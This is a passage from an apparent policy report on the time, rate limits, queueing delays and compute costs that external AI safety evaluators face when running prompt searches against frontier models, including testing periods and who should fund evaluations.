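The current *nnsight* package supports part of this. One user can put several prompts into one pass and run separate code for each prompt, which can access only that prompt's rows. The package also includes a wrapper for vLLM. Its package page does not mention combining different users' experiments on NDIF, so it is unclear whether the service has adopted shared batches.

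The available measurements of NNsight's vLLM support all come from *vLLM-Lens*, whose developers compared it with their own add-on. In the test with 1,000 answers, version 0.6.3 of NNsight's vLLM wrapper was 10.6 times slower than *vLLM-Lens*. In a provisional test, a newer development version of NNsight matched the speed of *vLLM-Lens* on one processor but was 1.9 times slower on four. The four-processor result is more relevant to a 70-billion-parameter model, which does not fit on one processor at 16 bits. *vLLM-Lens* was not compared with NNsight running remotely on NDIF, so these results are little help in estimating how long an NDIF user would wait.

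Shared batches would help NDIF users who run small experiments much more than they would help the example search. If ten evaluators each submit a 100-token gradient request, the server could process them together in four passes instead of ten. But if each evaluator submits 512 candidates, the arithmetic takes 22 seconds whether or not the server combines the requests.

Taking turns also causes long waits when jobs are long. If the server finishes each request before starting the next, an example search sent as one session keeps everyone else waiting for about 19 minutes, and a full soft-prompt run keeps them waiting for nearly five hours. A host can prevent this by pausing the job between steps or limiting how long it may run. Sending one step at a time is slower for the evaluator but lets other users in after every step.

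### Tinker's clock cycles

Tinker already shares forward and backward passes between users who are training different LoRA adapters. Thinking Machines assigns each training job to a pool of machines that run in lockstep. In each clock cycle, the pool runs one round of passes for all the adapters with work waiting, then updates those adapters.

A user with a small batch waits as long as a user with a large one, because both have to wait for the cycle to end. The small batch still costs less, since Thinking Machines charges only for the computation each user's work requires. This arrangement suits someone who mainly wants to keep the bill low, but not someone who has to run 30,000 small steps in order, because each step has to wait for a cycle to end.

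The program on the user's laptop can make the wait much longer by sending requests at the wrong time. Suppose it sends `forward_backward` and waits for the result before sending `optim_step`:

1. The pool runs `forward_backward` in cycle 1.
2. The result reaches the laptop just after cycle 2 has started.
3. The program sends `optim_step`, which has missed cycle 2 and has to wait.
4. The pool runs `optim_step` in cycle 3.

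The step has taken three cycles. If the program sends both calls together, the pool runs both in cycle 1. But if the program waits for the results before sending the next batch, it misses cycle 2 again, and each step takes two cycles. To use every cycle, the program has to send the next batch while the pool is working on the current one.

Thinking Machines does not say how long the cycle lasts. If it lasted ten seconds, a run of 30,000 steps would take the following times.

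| What the program does | Cycles per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Waits between the two calls | 3 | 10.4 days |
| Sends both calls together, then waits | 2 | 6.9 days |
| Also sends the next batch ahead | 1 | 3.5 days |

The first row uses Thinking Machines' count and is probably too low for a long run. A program that also waits after `optim_step` would miss the start of cycle 4, so each step would take four cycles and the whole run would take nearly two weeks.

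The cycles also turn small network delays into longer waits. A program whose next request arrives a tenth of a second late waits for the same cycle as one whose request arrives nine seconds late. Moving the laptop closer to the server would therefore help only if the request then arrived before the next cycle began.

An older version of the guide from Thinking Machines adds that even a well-ordered program may need more than one cycle per step when the service is busy. A step can also take an extra cycle when nobody else is using the pool, because a cycle may start as soon as `forward_backward` arrives and leave `optim_step` for the next one. This extra cycle does not slow the job down.

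Thinking Machines advises against canceling and resending slow requests during busy periods, because Tinker prioritizes throughput over latency and a request that normally takes a minute can take much longer under load. If every request in a batch exceeds the user's time limit, the job makes no progress, and resending the requests slows the service further. Tinker already retries temporary failures automatically.

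### When the next input is unknown

In ordinary training, a user can send the second batch of timetabling puzzles before the first is finished, because the puzzles in it don't depend on what the model learns from the first.

A prompt search run from the laptop cannot send its next batch of candidates until it has the scores for the current one, because the new candidates are small changes to the current winner. The gradient request for the next step also needs the winning prompt.

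Tinker does not offer the input gradients that the example search needs, but another service with the same kind of clock might. Each step would then use one cycle for the gradient and another for the candidates, and would miss the cycle after each. At four cycles per step, the whole search would take 2,000 cycles, or more than five and a half hours at ten seconds per cycle. The same search takes 19 minutes on eight dedicated H100s. Requesting a gradient along with every candidate's score would reduce each step to two cycles, provided the extra backward passes did not make the cycles much longer.

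The evaluator can still use the missed cycles to run a second search, started from a different prompt, with each search sending its gradient requests while the other waits for results. Neither search would finish sooner, but the evaluator would have two results after five and a half hours instead of one. If both searches failed to bring out the skill, that would be somewhat better evidence that the model lacks it than a single failed search.

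## Queues, rate limits and short testing periods

Queues and rate limits can slow a remote search, and a deadline can end it before it finishes. A queued request waits until the server has dealt with the requests ahead of it. A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a user may send per minute, even when the servers are idle. The deadline is the date on which the evaluator loses access to the model.

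Sending fewer dependent requests reduces the time spent in queues, and testing fewer candidates makes it easier to stay within a rate limit. An evaluator who still can't finish in time needs a faster service or a later deadline.

### How long a queue takes

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and spends S seconds on the average request. If it is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average time from joining the queue to getting a result is

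T = S / (1 − ρ)

Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 model. It assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that their processing times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long), and that the load stays steady. A search loop doesn't quite fit these assumptions because it never has more than one request in the queue, but the formula is a fair guide when most of the traffic comes from other users.

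The table shows the result for requests that take one second to serve. The last column is that result multiplied by 1,000, the number of dependent requests in the example search.

| Share of time the server is busy | Average time per request | 1,000 requests in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 80% | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| 90% | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 95% | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
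| 98.3% | 60 seconds | 16.7 hours |

The evaluator's search runs five times faster on a server that is busy half the time than on one that is busy 90% of the time, but each request costs the host 1.8 times as much.

The formula can be far too optimistic when some users submit long jobs. A more general version, which allows any mix of job lengths, gives the average wait before service as

q = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

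where λ is the number of requests that arrive per second and E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. Because of the squaring, a few long jobs can dominate the result. If every request takes exactly one second and the server is busy 90% of the time, the wait is 4.5 seconds. Now suppose that one-second requests keep the server busy for half the time, and that sessions of 19 minutes, each running a whole example search, keep it busy for another 40%. The server is still busy 90% of the time, but the average wait is now 38 minutes.

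An evaluator should therefore ask a host how long other users' jobs may run, as well as how busy the service is.

### NDIF's load test

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how queueing affects response times on NDIF by simulating between 1 and 100 simultaneous users. Each user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and requested the output of one randomly chosen layer. The model ran on a single processor with 48 gigabytes of memory and handled each request in a separate forward pass. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times also varied more.

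Latency in this test should rise in a straight line with the number of users, rather than along the steep curve that the M/M/1 formula predicts near full load. Each simulated user had only one request in progress at a time, so 100 users could never put more than 100 requests in the queue. If n users each send a new request as soon as their previous result arrives, every request takes about n × S seconds.

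A service used mainly by evaluators running search loops would behave in much the same way. With ten loops and requests that take one second to process, each request would take about ten seconds to return, and an eleventh loop would slow all the others by a tenth.

The wider spread in request times makes little difference to the total time of a long search, because slow and fast requests average out over 1,000 requests. It adds more delay when the evaluator splits a step into parallel requests and has to wait for the slowest. The test also ran for only 30 seconds and used only short requests of similar size, so it doesn't show the delays that long sessions would cause.

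### Who goes next

Serving requests in order of arrival favors whoever sends the most. If an evaluator sends 512 candidates as separate one-second requests, another user who sends a single request a moment later waits more than eight minutes. If the host instead took one request from each user in turn, that user would wait about a second, and the evaluator's step would take only a second longer.

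Another approach is to give each user a quota. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists fair access among the reasons for its caps, since one customer with too many requests could slow the service for everyone. But a quota can hold back a search even when the processors would otherwise be idle.

On reserved machines, an evaluator's requests don't queue behind other users' requests. OpenAI sells something similar to its enterprise customers. *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes capacity that a customer buys in advance, on top of the normal rate limits, and can use even at peak demand. Reserved capacity works very well for a search loop that sends one request at a time, because its requests never wait for each other. It is much less suitable while an evaluator is still debugging, since the machines sit idle while the evaluator reads the results.

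### Why resending requests makes a queue longer

A program that resends slow requests can make a busy service slower. Suppose a server is busy 90% of the time, users give up on one request in 20 and resend it, and the server still completes the abandoned copies. The server is then busy 94.5% of the time, and a request that needs one second of processing takes 18 seconds on average instead of 10. More requests then exceed the users' time limits, and the users resend those too.

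Thinking Machines advises Tinker users against resending slow requests for this reason. It also warns that users' retries can multiply those its software already makes. If the software and the user's program each try a request three times, one request can turn into nine. The company recommends submitting large sets of independent requests all together and waiting for them to finish.

If the server refuses a request, however, the request loses its place in the queue and will never finish. OpenAI advises waiting at least as long as the error message specifies before retrying, plus a small random delay so that programs don't all retry at the same moment. If the message gives no time, the program should wait longer after each failure. Refused requests still count towards the limit, so a program that keeps resending them can remain over it.

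### Published rate limits

The caps on commercial interfaces give a rough idea of how much traffic a company will accept from one customer. Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* both list caps on requests per minute and tokens per minute, which rise with the customer's tier. The table shows how long the example search's 256,000 candidates would take under each cap if every candidate were a separate request. Anthropic caps input and output tokens separately, and the table uses its input cap.

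| Model and standard tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Time under the request cap | Time under the token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest | 4,000 | 2 million | 64 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 13,000 | 10 million | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest | 5,000 | 1 million | 51 minutes | 26 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 15,000 | 40 million | 17 minutes | 38 seconds |

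Both caps apply at once, so the longer of the two times applies. In every row, that is the time under the request cap, because the prompts are short. On the lowest Anthropic tier, the token cap would be tighter only for prompts of more than 500 tokens.

This limits how the evaluator can speed things up. Anthropic doesn't count input tokens read from a cache toward its rate limits, but caching doesn't reduce the number of requests. OpenAI suggests packing several prompts into one request, though its instructions appear to refer to an older interface that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Putting several candidates into a single prompt would not work either, because the model would read them together and their scores would not be independent.

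Customers may also need to build up to their full allowance. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes once it reaches a million input tokens per minute. On the highest tier, the example search would run at 10,000 requests per minute for 15 minutes before moving up to 15,000, and would take 22 minutes instead of 17.

These times are close to the 21 minutes of computation assumed so far for the remote service, so a cap of this size would have little effect on one example search. It becomes a serious obstacle when the evaluator scores each candidate on 20 puzzles, because the 5.12 million requests would take more than 21 hours on the lowest Anthropic tier and nearly six on the highest OpenAI tier.

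The comparison covers only traffic, because these public interfaces do not return the gradients that the example search needs. An interface built for evaluators could accept all 512 candidates in one request, which would reduce the whole search to 1,000 requests. The token cap would then be more likely than the request cap to limit the search.

Anthropic describes its rate limits as maximums and does not guarantee that customers can reach them, so a search may also have to wait in a queue. Each standard tier has a monthly spending cap. A customer who reaches the cap loses access until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap. This could end the search if the evaluator has only a week for testing.

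Of the two companies, only Anthropic has raised its limits since September 2025. That month, the software developer Simon Willison recorded that Anthropic's top standard tier allowed 2 million input tokens per minute, a fifth of the present figure for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's top tier already allowed 40 million tokens per minute for GPT-5.

### One endpoint for several testers

Outside evaluators who test a model before release may get a much smaller allowance than ordinary customers. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often have to share a single rate-limited endpoint (an address that accepts requests) with other testers. They quickly reach the cap and cannot run large or thorough evaluations in the time they have. Axios does not attribute this account to a named tester or say how high the caps are, so it is hard to tell how common or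 severe the problem is.

Even a high rate limit can leave each organization with little capacity when several share it. If five testers split 4,000 requests per minute equally, each gets 800. At that rate, one example search with separate requests takes five hours and 20 minutes, and a search with 20 puzzles per candidate takes nearly four and a half days. An unequal split could be worse, since one tester's large search could use up the allowance before the others' requests arrive.

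A company could prevent this by giving each tester a separate allowance. Anthropic already lets customers set limits for each "workspace", a division of an account, so that one team cannot use up the whole organization's quota. Other workspaces can use any capacity that one leaves unused. The same arrangement would protect testers from one another without wasting capacity, but it would not raise their total quota.

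Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that the underlying problem is that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He sees limited interfaces and short testing periods as results of this.

*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, lists five reasons why AI companies' staff can do more with models than outsiders can. It ranks cost and rate limits fourth, below unreleased models, delays before release and safeguards. The post is mainly about outsiders who use models to speed up their own research, and a search that sends hundreds of thousands of requests would probably reach a rate limit sooner than most of that work.

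### How long evaluators get

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate access, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations and gradients among the examples of such access. Signatories do not need outside evaluators if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

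Actual testing periods are often much shorter. Charnock and colleagues contrast the 20 business days with the week or less that evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blogger miclchen collected more cases, up to April 2026, from companies' and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table includes some of these cases. An AI model did most of the compiling and miclchen only spot-checked the result, so some entries may be wrong. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

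| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
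| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 20 weekdays before the release on August 7, though it is unclear whether its access lasted the whole time. The other periods in the table are all much shorter than the Code's benchmark. The table includes only cases with a published duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days where they used to get weeks, which agrees with the table's trend.

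Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the testing period was too short. It received a first version on January 24 and a second on January 26, ten days before the release, and it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. Faster processors would not have solved this, because Apollo lacked the time to design the tests.

### How many searches fit

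Once the program is ready, the number of searches it can complete depends on the length of access and the waiting time per request. The figures in the table are for a program that runs day and night, with each example search taking 1,280 seconds of computation plus the waiting time for its 1,000 dependent requests. Four weeks contain 20 business days if there are no public holidays.

| Access | Waiting per request | Time per search | Searches one after another | Searches in parallel |
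|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10 seconds | 3.1 hours | 38 | about 330 |
| 5 days | 60 seconds | 17 hours | 7 | about 330 |
| 4 weeks | 10 seconds | 3.1 hours | 214 | about 1,900 |
| 4 weeks | 60 seconds | 17 hours | 39 | about 1,900 |

An evaluator who runs one search at a time can make about as many requests in five days at 10 seconds per request as in four weeks at 60 seconds. Shortening the wait can therefore help as much as adding three weeks of access, and it may be easier for a company that doesn't want to delay a release. A rule that sets only the number of testing days doesn't account for how long each request takes.

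Nine parallel searches are enough to keep a service that processes 20,000 tokens per second fully occupied if the wait is 10 seconds, and 48 are enough if the wait is 60 seconds. The figures in the last column are upper limits because they assume that the evaluator gets the service's full speed throughout and that the extra requests don't lengthen the queue.

A shared rate limit would sharply reduce the number of searches. At 800 requests per minute, with a separate request for each candidate, an evaluator could complete only 22 searches in five days, however many ran at once.

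Parallel searches are also less useful than the same number run in sequence. They can start from different prompts or look for different skills, but the evaluator cannot use what one search reveals to improve another that is already running. For example, if the first search finds a prompt that makes the model print neat timetables full of clashes, the evaluator would want to change the score to penalize clashes and start again. At 60 seconds per request, five days is enough time for seven rounds, no matter how many searches run in each.

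Running requests in parallel doesn't speed up a single long search in which each request depends on earlier ones. The soft-prompt run makes 30,000 such requests and takes about 3.7 days at 10 seconds per request, so only one run fits into a five-day period. At 60 seconds per request, it takes 21 calendar days, which fits into the Code's 20 business days but not into any of the one-week periods in the earlier table.

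Evaluators can search for only part of the time they have access, because they also need time to prepare and to report their results. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before the release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had ten days between receiving the first version and delivering preliminary findings. If an evaluator with five days of access spends one getting the program to work and another writing up the results, the remaining three days are enough for only four searches at 60 seconds per request.

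A longer testing period also gives the company more time to change the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change considerably over 20 business days, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one the company releases. The problem would grow if testing started during training, as some evaluators told Axios it should. An evaluator who receives a new version halfway through can first score the best saved prompts on it, in a single request if the interface accepts them together, and then continue from whichever works best. Soft prompts and steering vectors may transfer less well because they depend on the model's exact internal numbers, so the evaluator may have to repeat some or all of the search.

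## What a search costs and who pays

The computation in one example search costs about $8.50 on rented processors. An evaluation may repeat the search for dozens of skills, from several starting prompts and with many puzzles per candidate, which can bring the total to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost also depends on the unit the host charges by, because each unit makes different ways of running the search expensive.

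### Paying by the hour or by the token

A GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor for one hour. The customer pays for the whole hour, whether the processor is testing candidates or waiting for someone to fix a bug. Evaluators can therefore save money by debugging on a small model first, filling every batch and shutting the machine down promptly. Leaving eight H100s running for twelve hours overnight costs $325 at the typical price, as much as 38 example searches.

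Under token billing, the customer pays only for the text that the model processes, so there is no charge for idle processors while the evaluator reads results. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists three prices per million tokens for most models on Tinker: one for reading input, one for generating text, and one for training, which covers a forward and a backward pass. The evaluator can save money by sending fewer tokens or by reusing a shared prefix, since cached input costs 80% to 90% less.

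The billing unit can change which search method is best. Tinker bills by token, and its largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), Qwen3.8-27B, costs about $0.70 per million tokens for input and about $4.10 for training. At the input price, testing all the candidates in the example search would cost $18. Probe sampling would reduce this to about $2.30. It would also add 500 dependent requests, but the evaluator pays nothing for the extra waiting.

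By contrast, requesting a gradient with every candidate saves about 500 requests but uses far more computation. Tinker doesn't sell input gradients, but a host that sold them at Tinker's training price would charge $105 for the search instead of $18, an extra 17 cents or so for each request saved. That could be worth paying when each request takes a minute and access ends within days.

Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, describes token billing as a transfer of risk, since the provider absorbs the cost of idle processors and builds it into the price. An evaluator who can keep rented processors busy therefore pays less by renting. The break-even point is

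u = (rental cost per million tokens on a busy processor) / (hosted price per million tokens)

where u is the share of the rented time that the processor spends working. Huynh puts it at around 40–50%. However, his own example of training an 8-billion-parameter model gives a lower figure. He estimates about 9 cents per million tokens on a rented A100, an older Nvidia processor, compared with 40 cents on Tinker at the time, so u is only 23%. Huynh writes for Beam, a company that rents out processors, but here his rule of thumb is kinder to Tinker than his numbers are.

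The computation for the example search on Qwen3.8-27B would cost about $3.25 on rented H100s and $18 on Tinker. Renting is therefore cheaper if the evaluator keeps the H100s busy more than about 18% of the time, not counting the staff time needed to set up the software.

### The price of one search

The example search takes 19 minutes on eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, or about two and a half H100-hours.

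*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) compares list prices from a range of providers, including Akash, the marketplace for rented processors that Narahari writes for. The table applies some of these prices to the search.

| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Example search |
|---|---|---|
| Spot (the provider can take the processor back at short notice) | about $1.70 | $4.25 |
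| Median of 53 providers, no commitment | $3.39 | $8.50 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), no commitment | $6.88 | $17 |
| Microsoft Azure, in a machine with eight H100s | $12.29 | $31 |

Spot rental suits a prompt search because the program can save its current prompt after every step and resume on another machine. The cheapest offers are often for a slower version of the H100 than the one assumed here, so the search would take more hours.

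Setting up a search can cost as much as running it. Downloading 140 GB of weights over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes 19 minutes, and if eight rented H100s sit idle during the download, the bill for a 19-minute search doubles. An evaluator can avoid this by storing the weights near the GPUs before the rental begins.

Some providers sell GPU time in advance. According to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), AWS charges $47.757 per hour for a prepaid block of eight H100s, or $1,146 for a full day. An evaluator with 76 searches ready could run them all in that day for about $15 each, while an evaluator with only one ready would pay the full $1,146 for it.

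The price of renting an H100 has been rising, although it is no longer Nvidia's newest processor. Narahari reports that the price under one-year contracts rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand from AI companies and users of open models. The extra 65 cents an hour adds $1.60 to one example search and $13,000 to an evaluation that needs 20,000 H100-hours.

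A comparable token price for a 70-billion-parameter model is harder to give because Thinking Machines retired both of its Llama models of that size in June 2026. Scaling up its price for Qwen3.8-27B in proportion to size gives a rough estimate of $1.81 per million input tokens, or $46 for the search. The computation costs a host 33 cents per million tokens on fully busy H100s at the median rental price.

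The next table gives the cost of processing the same 25.6 million candidate tokens on models that Tinker does offer. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Thinking Machines charges the training price even for a forward pass if it is requested through the training interface, so the same search can cost several times as much if the evaluator sends the candidates that way.

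| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Search at the input price | Search at the training price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $18 | $105 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $48 | $144 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $97 | $373 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $154 | $819 |

Computation explains only part of these differences. Inkling and GLM-5.3 use nearly the same number of parameters per token, but GLM-5.3's input price is twice Inkling's. Thinking Machines also lists Qwen3.6-27B at $1.86 per million input tokens, more than two and a half times the price of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size.

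For a closed frontier model, $4 per million input tokens is a useful reference price, between the input prices of GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. At that price, processing the same amount of text as the example search would cost $102, but this does not include gradients.

### Paying for an hour of training

According to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, OpenAI charges $100 for each hour that the training loop runs, billed by the second. Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, and the billed time includes generating answers, scoring them with the customer's grader (a scoring program or another model), updating the weights and running any validation tests.

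OpenAI does not charge for time in the queue, safety checks on the data or loading the model. In one of its examples, a job takes six hours and the customer pays for four, or $400. In another, the training loop crashes after three hours, losing the last hour of work, and the customer pays $200. The provider therefore bears the cost of its own congestion and failures, whereas someone who rents a GPU pays for the hour even if a crash wipes out the result.

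Because training is billed by the hour, a customer pays more if the grader is slow. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model can take ten times as long to grade an answer as a model that does not reason first. If the grader is one of OpenAI's models, the customer also pays for its tokens. Using fewer tokens lowers the charge for training time only if it also shortens the run. The guide doesn't specify how many processors the $100 covers, but at the median price it would rent about 29 H100s for an hour.

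Evaluators could also spend this money and learn very little. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that the method cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task, because there are no good answers to reinforce. The method might help a model that solves four timetabling puzzles in a hundred. If the model solves none, the evaluator would first need a prompt or worked examples that get it to succeed occasionally.

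Few evaluators can still buy reinforcement fine-tuning from OpenAI. The service works only with o4-mini, a model from 2025. OpenAI closed it on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used OpenAI's fine-tuning, and in July to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job on it. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could run reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini from more than a dozen of its cloud regions, but OpenAI had not yet announced its withdrawal, and Microsoft's service may not last much longer.

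### When the bill becomes serious

A single failed search is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, so evaluators need to run many. The table starts with one example search and adds one requirement per row, so each row includes all the rows above it.

| Added requirement | H100-hours | Rented at $3.39 per hour | Hosted at $4 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with one puzzle per candidate | 2.5 | $8.50 | $102 |
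| 20 puzzles per candidate | 50 | $170 | $2,050 |
| Five different starting prompts | 250 | $850 | $10,200 |
| 30 skills | 7,500 | $25,400 | $307,000 |
| Two versions of the model | 15,000 | $50,900 | $614,000 |
| One run in four fails and needs repeating | 20,000 | $67,800 | $819,000 |

The numbers of skills, starting prompts and failures are illustrative, but none is extreme. Testing 30 skills causes the largest single increase, followed by scoring each candidate on 20 puzzles.

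Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. The evaluator needs 167 H100s running day and night to fit 20,000 H100-hours into five days, compared with 30 over four weeks. The rental bill is the same, but 167 free processors are much harder to find at short notice when providers have sold most of their capacity.

An evaluator can lower the cost by putting the puzzle before the adjustable tokens, so that the server can reuse the shared prefix. A 72% saving in computation cuts the cost of the rented version from $67,800 to about $19,000. If cached tokens are priced at a fifth of the normal rate, the cost of the hosted version falls only to about $347,000, because the host still charges for cached tokens even though they need almost no computation.

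Longer tasks raise the cost much faster than extra searches do. The example search scores a candidate prompt by reading 100 tokens, but a test of hacking skill may have the model work as an agent for hours, running commands and reading the results. If one attempt uses a million tokens at $4 per million, testing 256,000 candidate prompts costs just over $1 million for a single search. An evaluator would have to search with a cheaper score, such as the probability of a correct first step, and try only the best few prompts on the full task.

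In July 2026, Axios reported that rapidly rising compute costs were putting financial pressure on researchers who test frontier models. As models improve, researchers need larger tests to measure the models' security skills, which use so much computation that they are becoming too expensive to build.

The test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At the lower price, one flaw costs as much as 5,900 example searches, so cheaper processors would do little to reduce the cost of such a test.

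### What it takes to run the weights locally

Running the search locally avoids the queue and the rate limit, but the evaluator needs enough memory to hold the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up 810 GB, compared with 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Two 80 GB H100s can hold the smaller model, with 20 GB to spare. One batch of soft-prompt training uses 8.4 GB of that for stored layer inputs and some more for the backward pass, so the job might fit on two H100s, but four would leave much more room.

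The 405-billion-parameter model's weights take up 810 GB, which is too much for a standard machine with eight H100s and 640 GB of memory. Two such machines hold the weights with 470 GB left over, and the layer inputs for a soft-prompt batch need only about 26 GB. The example search would use about 14.5 H100-hours on this model, or $49 at the median price, so the evaluator needs 16 H100s mainly for their memory. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would halve the weights to 405 GB and fit them on one machine, but would probably make the gradients less exact.

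These figures apply when the weights stay fixed or change only through a LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and running averages for every weight, which commonly brings the total memory to about 16 bytes per parameter. That is 1.1 terabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the memory of an eight-processor machine.

Narahari puts the price of a machine with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000. At the median rental price, the same money would rent eight H100s continuously for 13 to 16 months, and a buyer would also have to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs. Evaluators rarely need processors continuously, because they also have to design tests, read results and write reports. If the machine is busy a fifth of the time, buying takes five to seven years to pay off, and by then newer processors will probably have made it obsolete.

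Renting a machine or sharing one with other evaluators avoids most of this risk. Neither option gives access to a closed model, because the developer does not sell the weights.

### When the evaluator pays

An evaluator that pays for its own computation can decide which searches to run, and the developer cannot cut the budget if it dislikes the results. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company whose model it tests. Paying for its own computation is the most direct way for an evaluator to meet the financial part of this definition.

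The drawback is that the thoroughness of a test then depends on how much money the evaluator has. A university group might be able to pay $850 to test one skill from five starting prompts but not $68,000 for the full set in the table, and at hosted prices the full set could exceed its annual budget. The groups that can afford such tests may also be those with the closest commercial ties to AI companies.

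The forum post *Model access for third-parties* suggests that developers sell outside groups access to their best models without a markup. Its author is optimistic that philanthropic funding would then cover the rising costs, and thinks that outside groups could spend billions of dollars on AI work in the coming years. Most of this money would pay for using models in research, but access without a markup would also help evaluators.

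Evaluations could be much cheaper if developers sold access to their models at cost. If a closed model used 70 billion parameters per token, the evaluation in the table would take $67,800 of rented processor time but cost $819,000 at a list price of $4 per million tokens. The list price also has to cover idle capacity, staff, research and profit, so a developer might fairly charge something between the two.

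The post also proposes that philanthropic funders hedge against higher costs by investing in compute and in assets whose value rises with its price. This makes financial sense, but it would give funders a stake in the industry they help to scrutinize through their grants. A funder whose investments fall when an evaluation delays a major release has a conflict of interest, even if it never interferes. Evaluators would at least need to disclose that conflict.

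If philanthropy falls short, the post's author would lobby companies or governments to subsidize the computation. He expects this to be easier once evaluators have access and can show what they achieve with it.

### When the developer pays

The developer already owns or rents the processors and stands to profit from the model. It is reasonable to expect a company that creates a risk to pay for measuring it, as manufacturers in other industries pay for safety tests.

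Companies that sign the Code of Practice must give evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets" that allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". They must also fund engineering work to find software bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. A separate provision requires them to give independent external evaluators adequate resources too.

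This language covers several of the costs in the table, including failed runs and repeated searches. But the Code doesn't specify how much money or computation should go with its 20 business days of testing. A company could consider ten searches adequate when its evaluator thinks at least 250 are needed.

The Code also requires companies to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, which offers a possible standard for spending on tests. Its security rules describe non-state attackers as spending up to €1 million on an operation over several months. The Code does not apply this figure to capability tests, but a company that expects attackers with that much money would find it hard to justify giving its evaluators only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

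It is also unclear how a company can supply an evaluator's computation without making the evaluator financially dependent. Free use of the model under test probably creates less dependence than a fee, because the evaluator can't spend it on salaries or anything else. But an evaluator who receives processor time worth $800,000, and hopes for the same with the next model, has a reason to avoid offending the company. Charnock and colleagues argue that external reviewers help keep evaluations impartial because they have no clear conflict of interest, but this advantage is weaker when the company funds the work.

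Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tests are expensive partly because evaluators rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. Comments under *Model access for third-parties* illustrate how this reliance can influence what evaluators say in public. One commenter accepted that METR might keep special access private so that other groups wouldn't pester the company for it. The same commenter wanted access to be as cheap and low-risk for companies as possible while evaluators depend on their goodwill. Another objected that safety groups were making the companies' arguments for them. They were discussing access to unrestricted models, but free compute from companies could create the same pressure.

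Developers can pay by running an evaluator's searches for free, under an agreement like the one in which OpenAI promised Apollo computing power for independent tests, or by giving out credits for their public interfaces. At $4 per million tokens, $1,000 in credits covers the text of nearly ten example searches with one puzzle per candidate, but less than half of one search with 20 puzzles per candidate. Credits are more useful for trial-and-error searches than for searches that need gradients. Tinker gives new users $150 in credits, according to Huynh. That would cover about eight example searches on Qwen3.8-27B at the input price, or one at the training price.

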